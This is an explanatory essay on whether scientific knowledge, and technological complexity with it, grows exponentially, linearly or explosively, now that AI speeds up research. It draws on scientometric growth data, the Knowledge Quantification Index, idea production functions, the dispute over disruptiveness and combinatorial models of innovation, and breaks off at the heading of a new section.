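# Is AI making scientific knowledge grow exponentially, and what would that do to technological complexity?

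## What is being counted, and what the growth curves mean

Researchers in scientometrics, the statistical study of science, have tracked the growth of research since the mid-twentieth century, mainly by counting papers. By most of their estimates, the number of papers has grown by 3 to 6% a year for decades. In some fields, it has recently grown faster as large language models (LLMs) have spread. These AI models learn from huge amounts of text and can write, summarise, code and reason. *KnowMe Paper Radar* (2026) reports that the number of computer science preprints (papers made public before peer review) grew by 9.5% a year in 2020–2022 and by 25.2% a year in 2023–2025.

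Some people take a rise like this as a sign that knowledge itself now grows exponentially, and expect technologies to become more complex at a matching pace. Others see little more than an increase in papers. The disagreement is partly about words, since "science is growing exponentially" can refer to at least four different quantities, and people often use "exponential" for anything that goes up fast.

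### Output, discoveries, knowledge and complexity

Scientific output means the countable products of research, such as papers, preprints and patents. Output is easy to measure because databases list these products, and nearly every long data series on the growth of science tracks output.

Discoveries are new findings, such as a theorem, a particle or the cause of a disease. One paper may contain several discoveries or none. If two teams independently find the same thing and each publishes a paper, both papers report the same discovery.

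The knowledge stock is everything people know at a given time. Discoveries add to it, and it can shrink when people forget a result or find that it was wrong. Nobody can measure it directly, so researchers use stand-ins.

Technological complexity is how many different parts or pieces of knowledge a technology combines, and how intricately they depend on one another. It is a property of devices and processes, not of the literature, so more knowledge does not automatically increase it. For example, a new material may let an engineer replace five parts with one.

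In *Quantitative Measures of the Development of Science* (1951), the historian of science Derek de Solla Price warned that measuring is much easier than finding out what one has measured. He gave every paper equal weight, though he knew that some matter far more than others, and argued that the count would still work as an index of activity if the mix of good and bad papers stayed about the same. That condition may not hold when papers become easier to write.

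### Stocks and yearly rates

A stock is the amount that exists at one moment, and a yearly rate is the amount added in one year. *Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz, 2020) gives an example in which researchers have published 1,000 papers before a certain year and publish 100 during it, so the stock at the end of the year is 1,100 and the yearly rate is 100.

If the rate stays at 100 papers a year, the stock doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 in ten years. Its annual percentage growth falls from 10% to 5% because the same 100 papers are added to a larger stock. Even if the yearly rate falls, the stock keeps growing as long as additions exceed losses. Someone who writes that science is stagnating may therefore mean only that the yearly rate has stopped rising.

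If a new tool doubled the yearly rate and the rate then stayed constant, the stock would grow twice as fast, but still in a straight line. For exponential growth, the rate has to keep rising in proportion to the stock.

When growth has been exponential for a long time, the stock and the yearly rate rise by the same percentage each year, which is probably why people mix them up. Price noticed that in the two literatures he counted, authors working at the current pace could have produced everything written before them in about sixteen years. A literature that adds a sixteenth of itself each year doubles in about eleven years.

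### Four curves

Let $A$ be the stock, $A_0$ its initial size, $t$ the time in years, $K$ a ceiling, and $c$, $k$ and $b$ positive constants.

| Growth | Yearly addition | Stock after $t$ years | Percentage growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | $c$ | $A_0 + ct$ | $c/A$: falls towards zero, though the stock never stops growing |
| Exponential | $kA$ | $A_0e^{kt}$ | $k$: constant |
| Logistic | $kA(1 - A/K)$ | $\dfrac{K}{1 + \frac{K - A_0}{A_0}e^{-kt}}$ | $k(1 - A/K)$: falls, reaching zero at the ceiling |
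| Hyperbolic | $bA^2$ | $\dfrac{A_0}{1 - bA_0t}$ | $bA$: rises with the stock |

Growth is linear if existing knowledge neither helps nor hinders the search for more, so that a fixed number of researchers adds a fixed amount each year. Under exponential growth, each piece of knowledge leads to new pieces at a constant rate $k$, so a stock twice as large yields twice as much new knowledge each year. The doubling time is therefore constant at $\ln 2/k$, or about 14 years when $k$ is 5% a year.

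Logistic growth starts out almost exponentially, but its percentage growth rate falls as the stock nears a ceiling. Money, people, or the number of things there are to find might set that ceiling. The yearly addition peaks when the stock reaches half the ceiling and then shrinks, which gives the curve its S shape.

With hyperbolic growth, doubling the stock quadruples the yearly addition. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date, $t = 1/(bA_0)$. The economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that the human population had roughly followed this pattern over the very long run, with a growth rate roughly proportional to its size.

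If a stock of 100 initially grows by 5% a year, after ten years it will be 150 under linear growth, 162 under logistic growth with a ceiling of 1,000, 165 under exponential growth and 200 under hyperbolic growth. After fifty years it will be 350 under linear growth, about 640 under logistic growth and about 1,220 under exponential growth, while the hyperbolic formula reaches infinity in year 20. The exponential and logistic figures differ by less than 2% in year ten, so a short data series is a poor guide to whether growth is exponential or logistic.

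These four are not the only possibilities. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, an analysis of how AI might speed up its own development, uses a more general equation:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r$$

Here $dA/dt$ is the rate at which the stock grows, and $r$ sets how strongly that rate depends on the stock. Growth is linear when $r = 0$ and exponential when $r = 1$. When $r$ is above 1, the stock reaches infinity at a finite date. Values between 0 and 1 give growth that is faster than linear but slower than exponential. At $r = \tfrac{1}{2}$, for instance, the stock grows with the square of time. Evidence against exponential growth is therefore not enough to show that growth is linear. Ord also shows that growth can be faster than any exponential without reaching infinity at a finite date. If the rate is $A\log A$, the stock grows as an exponential of an exponential, which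 is finite at every date. Even when the equation does predict infinity, the real process need not reach it. A hyperbola can describe a process well until some limit that the equation leaves out slows growth, just as an exponential can describe the start of an S-curve.

In *Mathematics of Predicting Growth*, Nielsen (2015) recommends plotting the percentage growth rate against the size of the stock. Exponential growth then appears as a horizontal line, logistic growth as a falling straight line, and hyperbolic growth as a rising straight line through the origin. These patterns are harder to identify in practice because growth rates computed from real data fluctuate from year to year.

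### Price's doubling and Price's ceiling

Price's 1951 paper rested on two counts. The running total of items in *Physics Abstracts*, which summarises papers from all of physics, followed an exponential very closely between 1920 and 1937. The literature on determinants and matrices, a small branch of mathematics, doubled every 11.8 years from 1760 until about 1880, then grew linearly. Price compared research to exploration. In unknown country, each discovery draws in more explorers, so growth is exponential. Once the frontier has moved on, a constant number of workers develops the familiar territory at a constant pace. The literature as a whole could therefore keep growing exponentially while growth in one field after another became linear.

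In *Science Since Babylon* (1961), Price found that the number of journals doubled every fifteen years, or grew tenfold every half-century, which he called the "law of exponential increase", according to Infostory's *The Birth and Growth of Scientific Journals* (2013). In *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science*, Price (1965) put the doubling time at 10 to 15 years, sustained for nearly three centuries, and offered a mechanism. The average paper is cited once a year, and a new paper cites about twelve earlier ones, so each year's new papers equal a twelfth of the existing ones, or about 8%. This arithmetic holds for any literature with those two averages, so it restates the growth more than it explains it.

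Price did not expect the growth to last. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), he noted that scientists and engineers already made up a couple of percent of the American labour force. Another century of the same growth would require "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog". In their foreword to the enlarged edition, *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, Robert Merton and Eugene Garfield point out that the book was meant to convey the logistic shape of the growth more than its size. Price also allowed for other outcomes. A 1963 review in The New York Review of Books describes two of them. The curve might swing wildly near its ceiling, or conditions might change so much that a new S-curve would start from the top of the old one.

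In the 1965 paper, Price estimated that growth takes about three doubling periods to go from unrestricted to saturated. Scientific literature and manpower in the United States, the Soviet Union and several European countries had been falling short of the old trend since about 1950, so Price expected "virtual breakdown" there 30 to 45 years later, between 1980 and 1995. But Price thought developing countries could keep up the usual rate of doubling for the world as a whole.

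### Whether the levelling-off came

*The rate of growth in scientific publication and the decline in coverage* (Larsen and von Ins, 2010) compared several literature databases for 1907 to 2007 and found no indication that growth in the world's total scientific publications had slowed in the last fifty of those years. It also found that the Science Citation Index, the usual source for such statistics, covered a shrinking share of the literature, so anyone relying on it alone would underestimate growth.

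Bornmann and Mutz (2014), in *Growth rates of modern science*, measured growth in two ways, and the results show how much the choice of data matters. The number of papers in the Web of Science, a large database of journals, rose by about 3% a year from 1980 to 2012, doubling about every 24 years. They then sorted the 755 million references in those papers by the year of the work cited. By this measure, science grew by less than 1% a year until the mid-eighteenth century, by 2 to 3% until the period between the world wars, and by 8 to 9% after that. The database covers only part of what researchers publish, and counting references overstates growth because authors seldom cite very old papers, which makes past output look smaller than it was.

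In the 2020 study Bornmann and Mutz, now with Robin Haunschild, combined four databases reaching back as far as the seventeenth century and worked with cumulative totals. The stock of publications grew by 4.10% a year over the whole period, doubling every 17.3 years. The pace varied with history:

- 2.87% a year up to the end of the Napoleonic wars
- 5.62% during the Industrial Revolution
- 3.78% from 1881 to 1952, through two depressions and two world wars
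- 5.08% since 1952, a doubling time of 14.0 years

Bornmann and colleagues also tested Price's S-curve. They compared models using a score that rewards close fit and penalises extra parameters, where lower is better. For all publications, a single exponential scored 2,019 and a single logistic (S-shaped) curve 2,206. In the physical and technical sciences, the logistic curve did slightly better, scoring 3,331 against 3,346. But a series of exponentials with different growth rates scored far better than either single curve. This is strong evidence against one S-curve spanning three and a half centuries. It is weaker evidence on whether growth has recently begun to slow, because they did not fit an S-curve to the decades after 1952 alone.

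More recent counts show no such bend. *Growth of global science* (Tijssen, van Wijk and Yegros, 2026) finds that Web of Science output grew by 5.5% a year from 2000 to 2021, and concludes that Price "has been proved wrong". *Discovery* (2026), a report from NCSES, the US government's statistics centre for science, gives totals of 2.19 million articles in 2014 and 3.53 million in 2024. That works out at 4.9% growth a year, close to the average since 1952.

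Price's predictions held up better for single countries. American output rose by less than 3% over those ten years and has fallen since its peak in 2021. Germany and Britain barely grew, and Japan's output shrank. China and India supplied about two thirds of the world's increase. This is close to the pattern Price described in 1965, in which output levels off in rich countries while newcomers keep the total rising, but it arrived later than he predicted. The stock of British publications was still growing by 6.4% a year after 1983, in the years when he expected exponential growth to break down. Goodstein (1994) put the turning point earlier, arguing in *The Big Crunch* that the exponential expansion of science had ended around 1970 and that scientists had been trying to ignore it ever since.

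The argument about resources still applies. Tijssen and colleagues found that publications tripled from 2000 to 2021, while the number of university researchers in the countries they tracked doubled. Papers per researcher rose from 2.0 to 3.3 but have hardly changed since 2015. If that ratio stays flat, output can grow only as fast as the research workforce, which cannot grow exponentially forever. Tijssen and colleagues expect growth to slow and eventually level off.

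These figures all measure output. The few long series that try to measure knowledge show slower growth. The OECD's *Quantifying the "cognitive extent" of science and how it has changed* takes 10,000 phrases from the titles of about 3,000 papers published in a given year and counts how many are distinct. From 1900 to 2020, the number of papers grew roughly exponentially, while this measure of breadth grew linearly and slowed after 2004. This doesn't settle whether knowledge grows exponentially, because the count cannot exceed 10,000 and so could not have grown exponentially for long. But other proxies for knowledge show similar growth patterns. Zhang (2022), in *Growth Rates of Knowledge*, found that the number of articles in the English Wikipedia has grown slightly slower than linearly since 2006, compared with near-exponential growth in academic papers.

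Price also had a hunch that an author finds it about as hard to get from the first paper to the second as from the hundredth to the two-hundredth, so the logarithm of a paper count may measure achievement better than the count itself. The logarithm of an exponential is a straight line, which is one reason to think that knowledge grows by similar amounts each year while the number of papers grows exponentially. A second view is that the growth of knowledge accelerates, because ideas combine to produce new ones or because AI takes over more and more of the research. A third view keeps Price's S-curve and expects the growth of knowledge to level off.

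## The view that knowledge grows steadily while papers multiply

Price had only a hunch that achievement follows the logarithm of the paper count. In *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time*, Kang, Fu and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the stock of knowledge itself. They scored the citation networks linking 213 million publications from 1800 to 2020 and 7.6 million American patents from 1976 to 2020. Both scores grew almost linearly, while the number of papers grew exponentially.

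### How the index works

Their measure is the Knowledge Quantification Index (KQI), which Wang, Kang and colleagues introduced a year earlier in *Quantifying knowledge from the perspective of information structurization* (2023). It is based on the idea that people gain knowledge by organising information, and that good organisation makes information shorter to describe.

Shannon entropy is the average number of bits, or yes-or-no answers, needed to pick one item out of a collection. Four equally likely items take two bits each, since their codes can be 00, 01, 10 and 11. Structural entropy is the same average after the items are sorted into nested groups. Members of a group share the beginning of their code, as neighbouring houses share a postcode. In an example from Wang and colleagues, grouping four items cuts the average from 2 bits to 1.5, and the KQI is the difference, 0.5 bits.

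In a citation network, each group consists of a paper and everything that builds on it, directly or through other papers. If $H^1$ is the Shannon entropy of the network and $H^T$ its structural entropy, the KQI of the whole network is

$$K = H^1 - H^T$$

Kang and colleagues calculate this difference in three steps:

1. They give each paper a volume $V$, which is the number of citations it has received plus a share of the volume of every paper that cites it. A citing paper with $d$ references passes on $1/d$ of its volume to each of them.
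2. They score each paper $\alpha$ by summing over the earlier papers $\beta$ that it cites, where $W$ is the number of citations in the network:

$$K_\alpha = \frac{V_\alpha}{dW}\sum_{\beta}\log_2\frac{dV_\beta}{V_\alpha}$$

3. They add up the scores of all papers.

A paper scores well if much of the literature cites it, directly or through other papers, and if the papers it cites have large volumes of their own. Wang and colleagues compare these two conditions to truth and justification, from the philosophical definition of knowledge as justified true belief. The comparison is loose, since a false result raises the KQI as much as a true one if people cite and build on it equally.

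The index ranks researchers well. Every winner of the Nobel prize in economics is in the top thousandth of authors by KQI, while only 51.7% are in the top thousandth by h-index, a common measure based on citation counts. But an index that ranks researchers well may still be a poor measure of how fast total knowledge grows.

### A straight line with bends

The publication data come from the Microsoft Academic Graph and contain 1.76 billion citations. Early citations were too sparse to connect the network, so Kang and colleagues could calculate the KQI only from 1920 for papers and from 1990 for patents. They fitted a straight line and an exponential to the first 70% of each series and used the last 30% to check the forecasts. The straight line forecast both series better.

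This comparison is less decisive than it sounds. It included only two curves, and the exponential was fitted to the logarithms of the data but scored on the original scale, which puts it at a disadvantage. An earlier preprint from the same group, *Exploring the Disproportion Between Scientific Productivity and Knowledge Amount* (Fu, Kang and colleagues, 2021), reported that a straight line explained at least 95% of the variation in KQI in 86.8% of 311 fields between 1970 and 2020. But a straight line also explains about 96% of the variation in a quantity that grows by exactly 3% a year for fifty years, so meeting the 95% threshold does not rule out exponential growth.

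In most fields, the KQI's growth also changes pace, following one straight line for some decades and then bending onto another. In physics, for example, the bends come around 1954, 1976 and 2004. Kang and colleagues found that bends were more common when a field had recently produced a highly disruptive paper, meaning one that later authors cite without citing the work it built on. They suggest that people mistake the faster growth around a breakthrough for a lasting exponential. The number of papers showed no unusual change at the bends, so the KQI measures something that a paper count misses. But a series of straight lines, each steeper than the last, can also approximate an exponential.

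Kang and colleagues found that 9.27% of publications account for 90.73% of the KQI. The two figures add up to 100% because the team chose the point on the curve where they do. Some of the concentration comes from age, since later work has had more time to build on older papers, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the index puts recent work at a disadvantage.

As a check that doesn't depend on citations, Kang and colleagues collected 61 mathematical conjectures proved since 1960 and measured how long each had been open. The times range from two years for the art gallery problem to 387 for the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. The average showed no significant trend, which they take as a sign of steady progress. But this average can mislead, because if AI systems clear a backlog of old problems, as they began to do in 2026, it rises and progress appears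 to slow. The number of proofs per decade is more informative. The list has 10 from each of the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s, 19 from the 2000s and 9 from the 2010s. That looks roughly steady apart from the 2000s, though the conjectures come from a Wikipedia list and expert advice, so the count depends on which ones people remembered.

### How much of the line comes from the formula

The KQI is built from logarithms, and the logarithm of an exponentially growing quantity grows linearly. The formula might therefore show steady growth in knowledge whenever the number of papers grows exponentially.

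Suppose every paper cites just one earlier paper. The KQI then equals the average of $\log_2(W/V)$ over all citations, where $V$ is the volume of the cited paper. That volume is at least 1, so the KQI cannot exceed $\log_2 W$, which is less than the logarithm of the number of papers. For 213 million papers the limit would be about 28. Doubling the number of papers would raise the limit by 1, so exponential growth in papers would allow at most linear growth in KQI.

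The limit no longer holds when papers cite several others, as real papers do (about eight on average in this database). The method splits a paper among its references, then splits each part again among the references of those references. Fu and colleagues point out that if every paper has two references, a paper in the tenth generation ends up in $2^{10}$ fragments. This splitting allows a higher KQI.

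In a simple imaginary literature, papers appear in layers, and each paper cites two papers from the layer before. In one version, every layer has two papers. In the other, each layer has twice as many papers as the one before, and papers in the same layer are cited equally often. The final layer has not been cited yet.

| Layers | Papers, constant output | KQI | Papers, doubling output | KQI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
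| 10 | 20 | 6.1 | 2,046 | 15.7 |
| 20 | 40 | 11.3 | about 2.1 million | 35.6 |
| 30 | 60 | 16.3 | about 2.1 billion | 55.6 |

With ten layers of two papers each, the KQI is already above 4.3, the logarithm of the number of papers. Yet it rises by about half a bit per layer when output is constant and by two bits when output doubles, so faster growth in papers makes the line steeper but still nearly straight. In a real literature, the layers correspond to generations of papers, which arrive at regular intervals as long as authors keep citing work of about the same age.

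Fu and colleagues found a similarly weak link between the KQI and the number of papers in a model where new papers are more likely to cite papers that already have many citations. If the average paper in this model has ten references, the KQI grows with roughly the eleventh root of the number of papers, so doubling the literature raises the KQI by less than 7%.

The linear trend is therefore largely built into the measure. If citing habits were stable, the KQI would rise almost linearly whether researchers made more discoveries each year, fewer, or the same number. Someone who already believes that knowledge grows with the logarithm of the literature can use the KQI to make that belief precise, but the linear trend is not independent evidence for it. Changes in slope and differences between fields may still be informative.

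### Title phrases and prizes

Staša Milojević's measure of breadth, the count of distinct phrases in paper titles, doesn't have this problem. It rose roughly linearly from 1900 and slowed after 2004. According to the OECD essay, breadth grew fastest just after the Second World War and in the years after Sputnik's launch, when governments spent heavily on science. Physics, astronomy and biology are still broadening, while engineering and chemistry appear to have stalled and medicine has narrowed since about 2009.

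The phrase count, though, measures only how varied each year's research is, not the total knowledge accumulated over time. Because the samples are all the same size, the count also cannot show whether a thousand times as many papers cover more topics in total. And researchers can learn a great deal about one subject without needing new words for their titles.

Zhang also found near-linear growth in other counts, including the academic categories in Wikipedia and the research fields in the Microsoft Academic Graph. But the number of Wikipedia editors followed much the same curve as the number of articles, so volunteers' time may limit the encyclopaedia's growth more than the supply of topics does.

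*Could AI slow science?*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, describes a survey in which Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen asked scientists to compare Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s. The scientists rated the later discoveries about as highly as the earlier ones, despite the huge growth in funding and staff. This is reasonable evidence that the best work has not become more important. It is weak evidence about the amount of important work, since the number of prizes is fixed. Matt Clancy found that the share of prizewinning discoveries less than twenty years old fell from 90% in 1970 to 50% in 2015. Either great discoveries are becoming rarer, or there are more of them than the prizes can recognise, so a queue has built up.

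### More researchers for the same progress

Economists compare progress with the effort that goes into it. They use an idea production function, an equation that gives the rate of new ideas from research effort and the existing knowledge stock. A common form is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \alpha R A^{\phi}$$

Here $A$ is the knowledge stock, $R$ is research effort (often the number of researchers), and $\alpha$ is a constant. The exponent $\phi$ sets how much existing knowledge helps or hinders the search for more. If effort is constant, $\phi$ plays the same role as $r$ in Ord's equation.

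In the model that won Paul Romer a Nobel prize in 2018, $\phi$ is 1. The percentage growth rate is then $\alpha R$, so doubling the number of researchers should double the growth rate. In *What Does It Mean for Science to Slow Down?*, Ritter (2026) notes that postwar American data completely contradict this prediction. Research has expanded enormously, yet productivity grows more slowly than in the 1950s and 1960s.

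If $\phi$ is below 1, a constant number of researchers produces ever slower percentage growth in knowledge. If the number of researchers rises by $n$ per cent a year, growth in knowledge settles at $n/(1-\phi)$ per cent a year. Knowledge can therefore grow exponentially only while the research workforce does. AI matters to this argument mainly because it could add research effort without adding people.

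In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb looked for this pattern in particular industries. They defined research productivity as the percentage growth rate of some useful quantity divided by the research effort behind it.

- **Chips:** The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but by 2014 this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell by 6.8% a year.
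- **Crops:** Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat grew at a fairly steady pace while research on them expanded. Research productivity fell by about 5% a year on average.
- **Medicine:** Research productivity in new drugs fell by 3.5% a year between 1970 and 2015, or about fivefold in total. For years of life saved from cancer and heart disease, the decline depended heavily on whether they measured effort by publications or by clinical trials.

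For the American economy as a whole, they estimated that research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s.

These are strong results about how much research effort progress takes, and they come from measures of what technology can do, not from citations. The findings of Bloom and colleagues fit either exponential or linear growth, depending on whether one counts the transistors on a chip or the doublings of that number. The number of transistors grew exponentially, while the doublings came at a steady rate of one every two years, each taking about 14% more researchers than the last. In general, if every step takes a fixed percentage more effort than the one before, exponentially growing effort produces linear progress.

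In *Additive Growth* (2022), Thomas Philippon argued that total factor productivity, the amount an economy produces from given quantities of labour and capital, grows linearly. He found that constant yearly increases fit the data better than the constant percentage growth economists usually assume, both in the United States since the Second World War and in many other countries. On this account, new ideas add to what people can do but don't multiply it, so the percentage growth rate falls even when nothing has gone wrong.

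If Philippon is right, part of the fall in research productivity comes from measuring progress in percentages, but only a small part. Bloom and colleagues estimate that American research effort has risen about 23-fold since the 1930s, so if the yearly additions to economic productivity have stayed the same size, the average researcher now contributes far less to them. Economic productivity is also an indirect measure of knowledge, because it depends on how quickly firms adopt new ideas, and many discoveries never affect it.

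### The dispute over disruptiveness

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in Nature that papers and patents had become much less disruptive. They used the CD index, which compares three groups of later papers:

$$CD = \frac{n_i - n_j}{n_i + n_j + n_k}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of later papers that cite the paper in question but none of its references, $n_j$ the number that cite both, and $n_k$ the number that cite only the references. Curry and Waltman (2026) explain in *Disruption eruption* that the index is based on the assumption that a paper has broken with earlier work if people cite it and no longer cite what came before. The index runs from −1, for a paper that consolidates earlier work, to 1, for one that replaces it. The average for papers in the physical sciences fell from 0.36 in 1945 to about 0 in 2010.

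Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found that missing references can inflate the score. If the database lists no references for a paper, $n_j$ and $n_k$ are zero, and a single citation gives the paper a perfect score of 1. A bug in plotting software had hidden 972,161 papers with this score from the 2023 charts, though they still counted towards the averages. When Holst and colleagues checked 100 papers with a perfect score and no listed references, 93 had references in the original document. Missing references are more common in older records, so the average score falls as record-keeping improves. Without the perfect scores, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank considerably for patents.

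The KQI has the same weakness. Wang and colleagues single out Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* as a groundbreaking work that cites nothing, but the paper cites Harry Nyquist and Ralph Hartley on its first page.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that the critics' own database was worse than theirs. About a fifth of the records they could match were not research, and the sample included 456 *For Dummies* guides and 26 Dr. Seuss books. Park and colleagues removed every work without references from the critics' data and still found that average disruptiveness fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010, a slightly larger change than the shift towards citing older papers. They also count nearly 100 studies that report a decline, including some that don't use citations.

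Both sides seem to be partly right. When Park and colleagues adjusted for missing references in their original data, the index still fell by 0.082. With more than 22 million papers, almost any trend would be statistically significant, so the size of the fall matters more, and it is much smaller than the fall in the 2023 averages. The critics have also softened their claim, judging by the title of the latest response in Nature, Park, Leahey and Funk's *Reply to: Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption* (August 2026). Outsiders cannot easily settle the remaining disagreement, because licensing rules kept the paper-level data out of the public files. Curry and Waltman think the dispute supports the case for more open research methods in the study of science.

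Even if the decline in average disruptiveness is real, breakthroughs may not have become rarer, because a growing number of ordinary papers also lowers the average. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the yearly number of highly disruptive works in the 2023 study stayed roughly constant. If those works were the breakthroughs, their total would have grown linearly, which would be more direct evidence of steady growth than the average can give. But the index does not rate the paper on AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as disruptive, so it probably misses other breakthroughs too.

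## The view that ideas multiply by combining

The opposite of Philippon's additive view is that every new idea is also an ingredient for later ones. Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, give the example of the aeroplane, which combined the glider with the internal combustion engine. Anyone who improved either one also gave others more things to try next.

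The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of ideas. Ten ideas can form 45 pairs, or 1,013 groups of two or more. Twenty ideas can form 190 pairs, or more than a million groups. If a fixed share of combinations were useful, however small, the stock of ideas would grow faster than exponentially.

### The adjacent possible

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the term "adjacent possible" for everything that people could make next from what already exists. The Space Shuttle, for instance, could not have come before rocketry. Koppl and colleagues, Kauffman among them, turned the idea into an equation:

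$$\Delta M = \alpha_1 M + \alpha_2\binom{M}{2} + \alpha_3\binom{M}{3} + \cdots + \alpha_M\binom{M}{M}$$

Here $M$ is the number of different goods at the start of a time step, $\Delta M$ is the number of new ones people add during it, and $\binom{M}{i}$ is the number of ways to choose $i$ goods out of $M$. The constant $\alpha_i$ is the share of those choices that lead to a useful new good in one time step. It gets smaller as $i$ rises because larger combinations are harder to make work. The first term, $\alpha_1 M$, covers improvements to a single good, such as a better axe.

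*The TAP equation* (Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues, 2022) shows how fast combining goods can increase their number. If every combination of two or more goods produced a new one, a stock of 2 would grow to 3, then 7, then 127, then about $10^{38}$. Real success rates are far lower, but a low rate mostly delays the explosive growth.

If people could combine only two goods at a time, the number of new goods each year would be roughly proportional to the square of the number that already exist. This is hyperbolic growth, with $r = 2$ in Ord's equation. If people could also combine three or four at a time, $r$ would rise to 3 or 4 once there were many goods.

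### A long wait, then a sudden rise

The equation leaves nothing to chance and has no way for goods to disappear. Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, built a random version that allows for both. In their main example, every group of $i$ items produces a new item at an average rate of $P\alpha^i$ per unit of time, where $P$ and $\alpha$ are constants. Adding up all the groups that $n$ items can form gives a total rate of

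$$\lambda_n = P\left[(1+\alpha)^n - 1\right]$$

The average wait for the next item is $1/\lambda_n$. If nothing is ever lost, the mean time until the number of items becomes infinite is the sum of all these waits, starting from the initial number $M_0$:

$$E[T] = \sum_{n=M_0}^{\infty} \frac{1}{\lambda_n}$$

The sum has infinitely many terms, but they shrink so fast that the total is finite. With 10 starting items, $\alpha = 0.01$ and $P = 1$, the average wait for the eleventh item is 9.6 units of time. With 100 items, the wait for the next is 0.6 units, and with 1,000 items it is about 0.00005. The waits add up to 241.73 units, most of which pass while there are still few items:

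| Growth in the number of items | Average time taken |
|---|---|
| 10 to 20 | 67 |
| 20 to 40 | 61 |
| 40 to 80 | 52 |
| 80 to 160 | 38 |
| 160 to 320 | 19 |
| 320 to 640 | 4 |
| 640 to infinity | 0.2 |

During the first 150 units of time, the stock of items grows almost exponentially, with a doubling time that shortens only slightly, though it looks flat on a chart tall enough to show the end. When items are few, nearly all new ones come from modifying single items, at a rate of about 1% per unit of time, and combinations become the main source later.

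Cortês and colleagues studied a version of the model in which modification is common and combination is very rare. The stock grew by 1% a step for about 210 steps and then exploded, with essentially no warning during the exponential stretch. A long record of steady exponential growth therefore does not rule out a later explosion, though it is not evidence for one.

Steel and colleagues give the standard deviation of the time to explosion as 12.26 units, which seems to be a mistake. The waits are independent, so the variance is the sum of their squares, and the first two waits alone (9.6 and 8.6 units) give a standard deviation of 12.9. All the waits together give about 28. The times in their ten simulated runs have a spread of only about 11 units, less than one would expect from the corrected figure. The mean is right, but the date of an explosion is probably harder to predict than their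 paper suggests.

Steel and colleagues proved that if each item can disappear at a constant rate, the stock eventually either explodes or dies out, with probability 1, rather than settling into a steady state. Losses rise in proportion to the number of items, while the number of combinations rises faster, so any balance between them is unstable. They then simulated the example with each item having a 1% chance of disappearing per unit of time, which almost exactly offsets the modifications. Seven of ten runs exploded and three died out. Runs that reached about 100 items exploded soon afterwards, but before that point a run could still either explode or die out.

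Setting the loss rate just below the critical rate doesn't delay the explosion much either. In one case that Cortês and colleagues computed, the critical rate was 0.5% a step. With no losses, the explosion came after 85 steps, compared with 167 steps at a loss rate of 0.4% and 686 at 0.4999%. If this model describes modern science, with its millions of results, forgetting some of them at a constant rate will not noticeably slow science down.

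### Inventions that grow old

A different kind of forgetting does prevent the explosion. Solé, Amor and Valverde (2014), in *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation*, assumed that inventions stay on record but become less useful as ingredients. They measured an invention's age by how many newer inventions there are. In one version, usefulness falls exponentially with age, and when inventions combine in pairs, the number of inventions $N$ grows at the rate

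$$\frac{dN}{dt} = \frac{\mu}{\gamma^2}\left(1 - e^{-\gamma N}\right)^2$$

$\mu$ sets how readily inventions combine and $\gamma$ how quickly they age. While $N$ is small, the rate is close to $\mu N^2$, so growth starts hyperbolic. Once $N$ is large, the bracket is nearly 1 and the rate settles at $\mu/\gamma^2$, so growth becomes linear because inventors always have about the same number of up-to-date inventions to combine.

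This works because of how age is measured. Each new invention makes the older ones more obsolete, so faster invention also means faster ageing. The losses in the model of Steel and colleagues do not work because items disappear at a constant rate per year, which faster invention can outrun.

Solé and colleagues also tried a gentler form of ageing, in which usefulness falls as a power of age, $(\text{age})^{-\gamma}$, so that old inventions never quite drop out. If each new invention combines $k$ earlier ones, the stock still reaches infinity at a finite date when

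$$k > \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

For pairs, this means any $\gamma$ below one half. So the outcome depends on whether there is a typical age beyond which inventions are practically useless.

The evidence on how quickly inventions age is mixed. Solé and colleagues illustrate exponential ageing with an invention that loses half its usefulness after about 350,000 newer ones appear. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) reports that the United States granted 390,000 patents in 2019 alone, so at that rate a patent would lose half its usefulness in less than a year. Jones also cites a finding by Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas that more than 80% of the technologies ever developed still feature in new patents. This makes such rapid ageing look unlikely, although a technology can stay in use long after most of the individual patents on it are obsolete.

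### More combinations than anyone can test

Even if old ideas stayed useful forever, someone would still have to try out the combinations. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, modelled research on the work of plant breeders, who cross existing varieties and then use the successful offspring in further crosses. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* works through an example of this process in which growth looks roughly exponential for five periods. By the sixth, each period's new ideas vastly outnumber all earlier ones.

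Weitzman argued that growth is limited less by our ability to produce potential ideas than by our ability to process them into usable form. Suppose a field has 1,000 ideas and its laboratories can test 100 pairs a year. The ideas form 499,500 pairs, which would take about 5,000 years to test. Another 1,000 ideas would quadruple the number of pairs, but the laboratories would still test 100 a year. With such a backlog, progress depends on the money and people available for testing, and more combinations help only if they include better ones.

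This is a strong objection to using the number of combinations as a forecast, but it does not imply a particular growth rate. If testing capacity grew exponentially, the number of tested ideas could too.

### Better recipes become rarer

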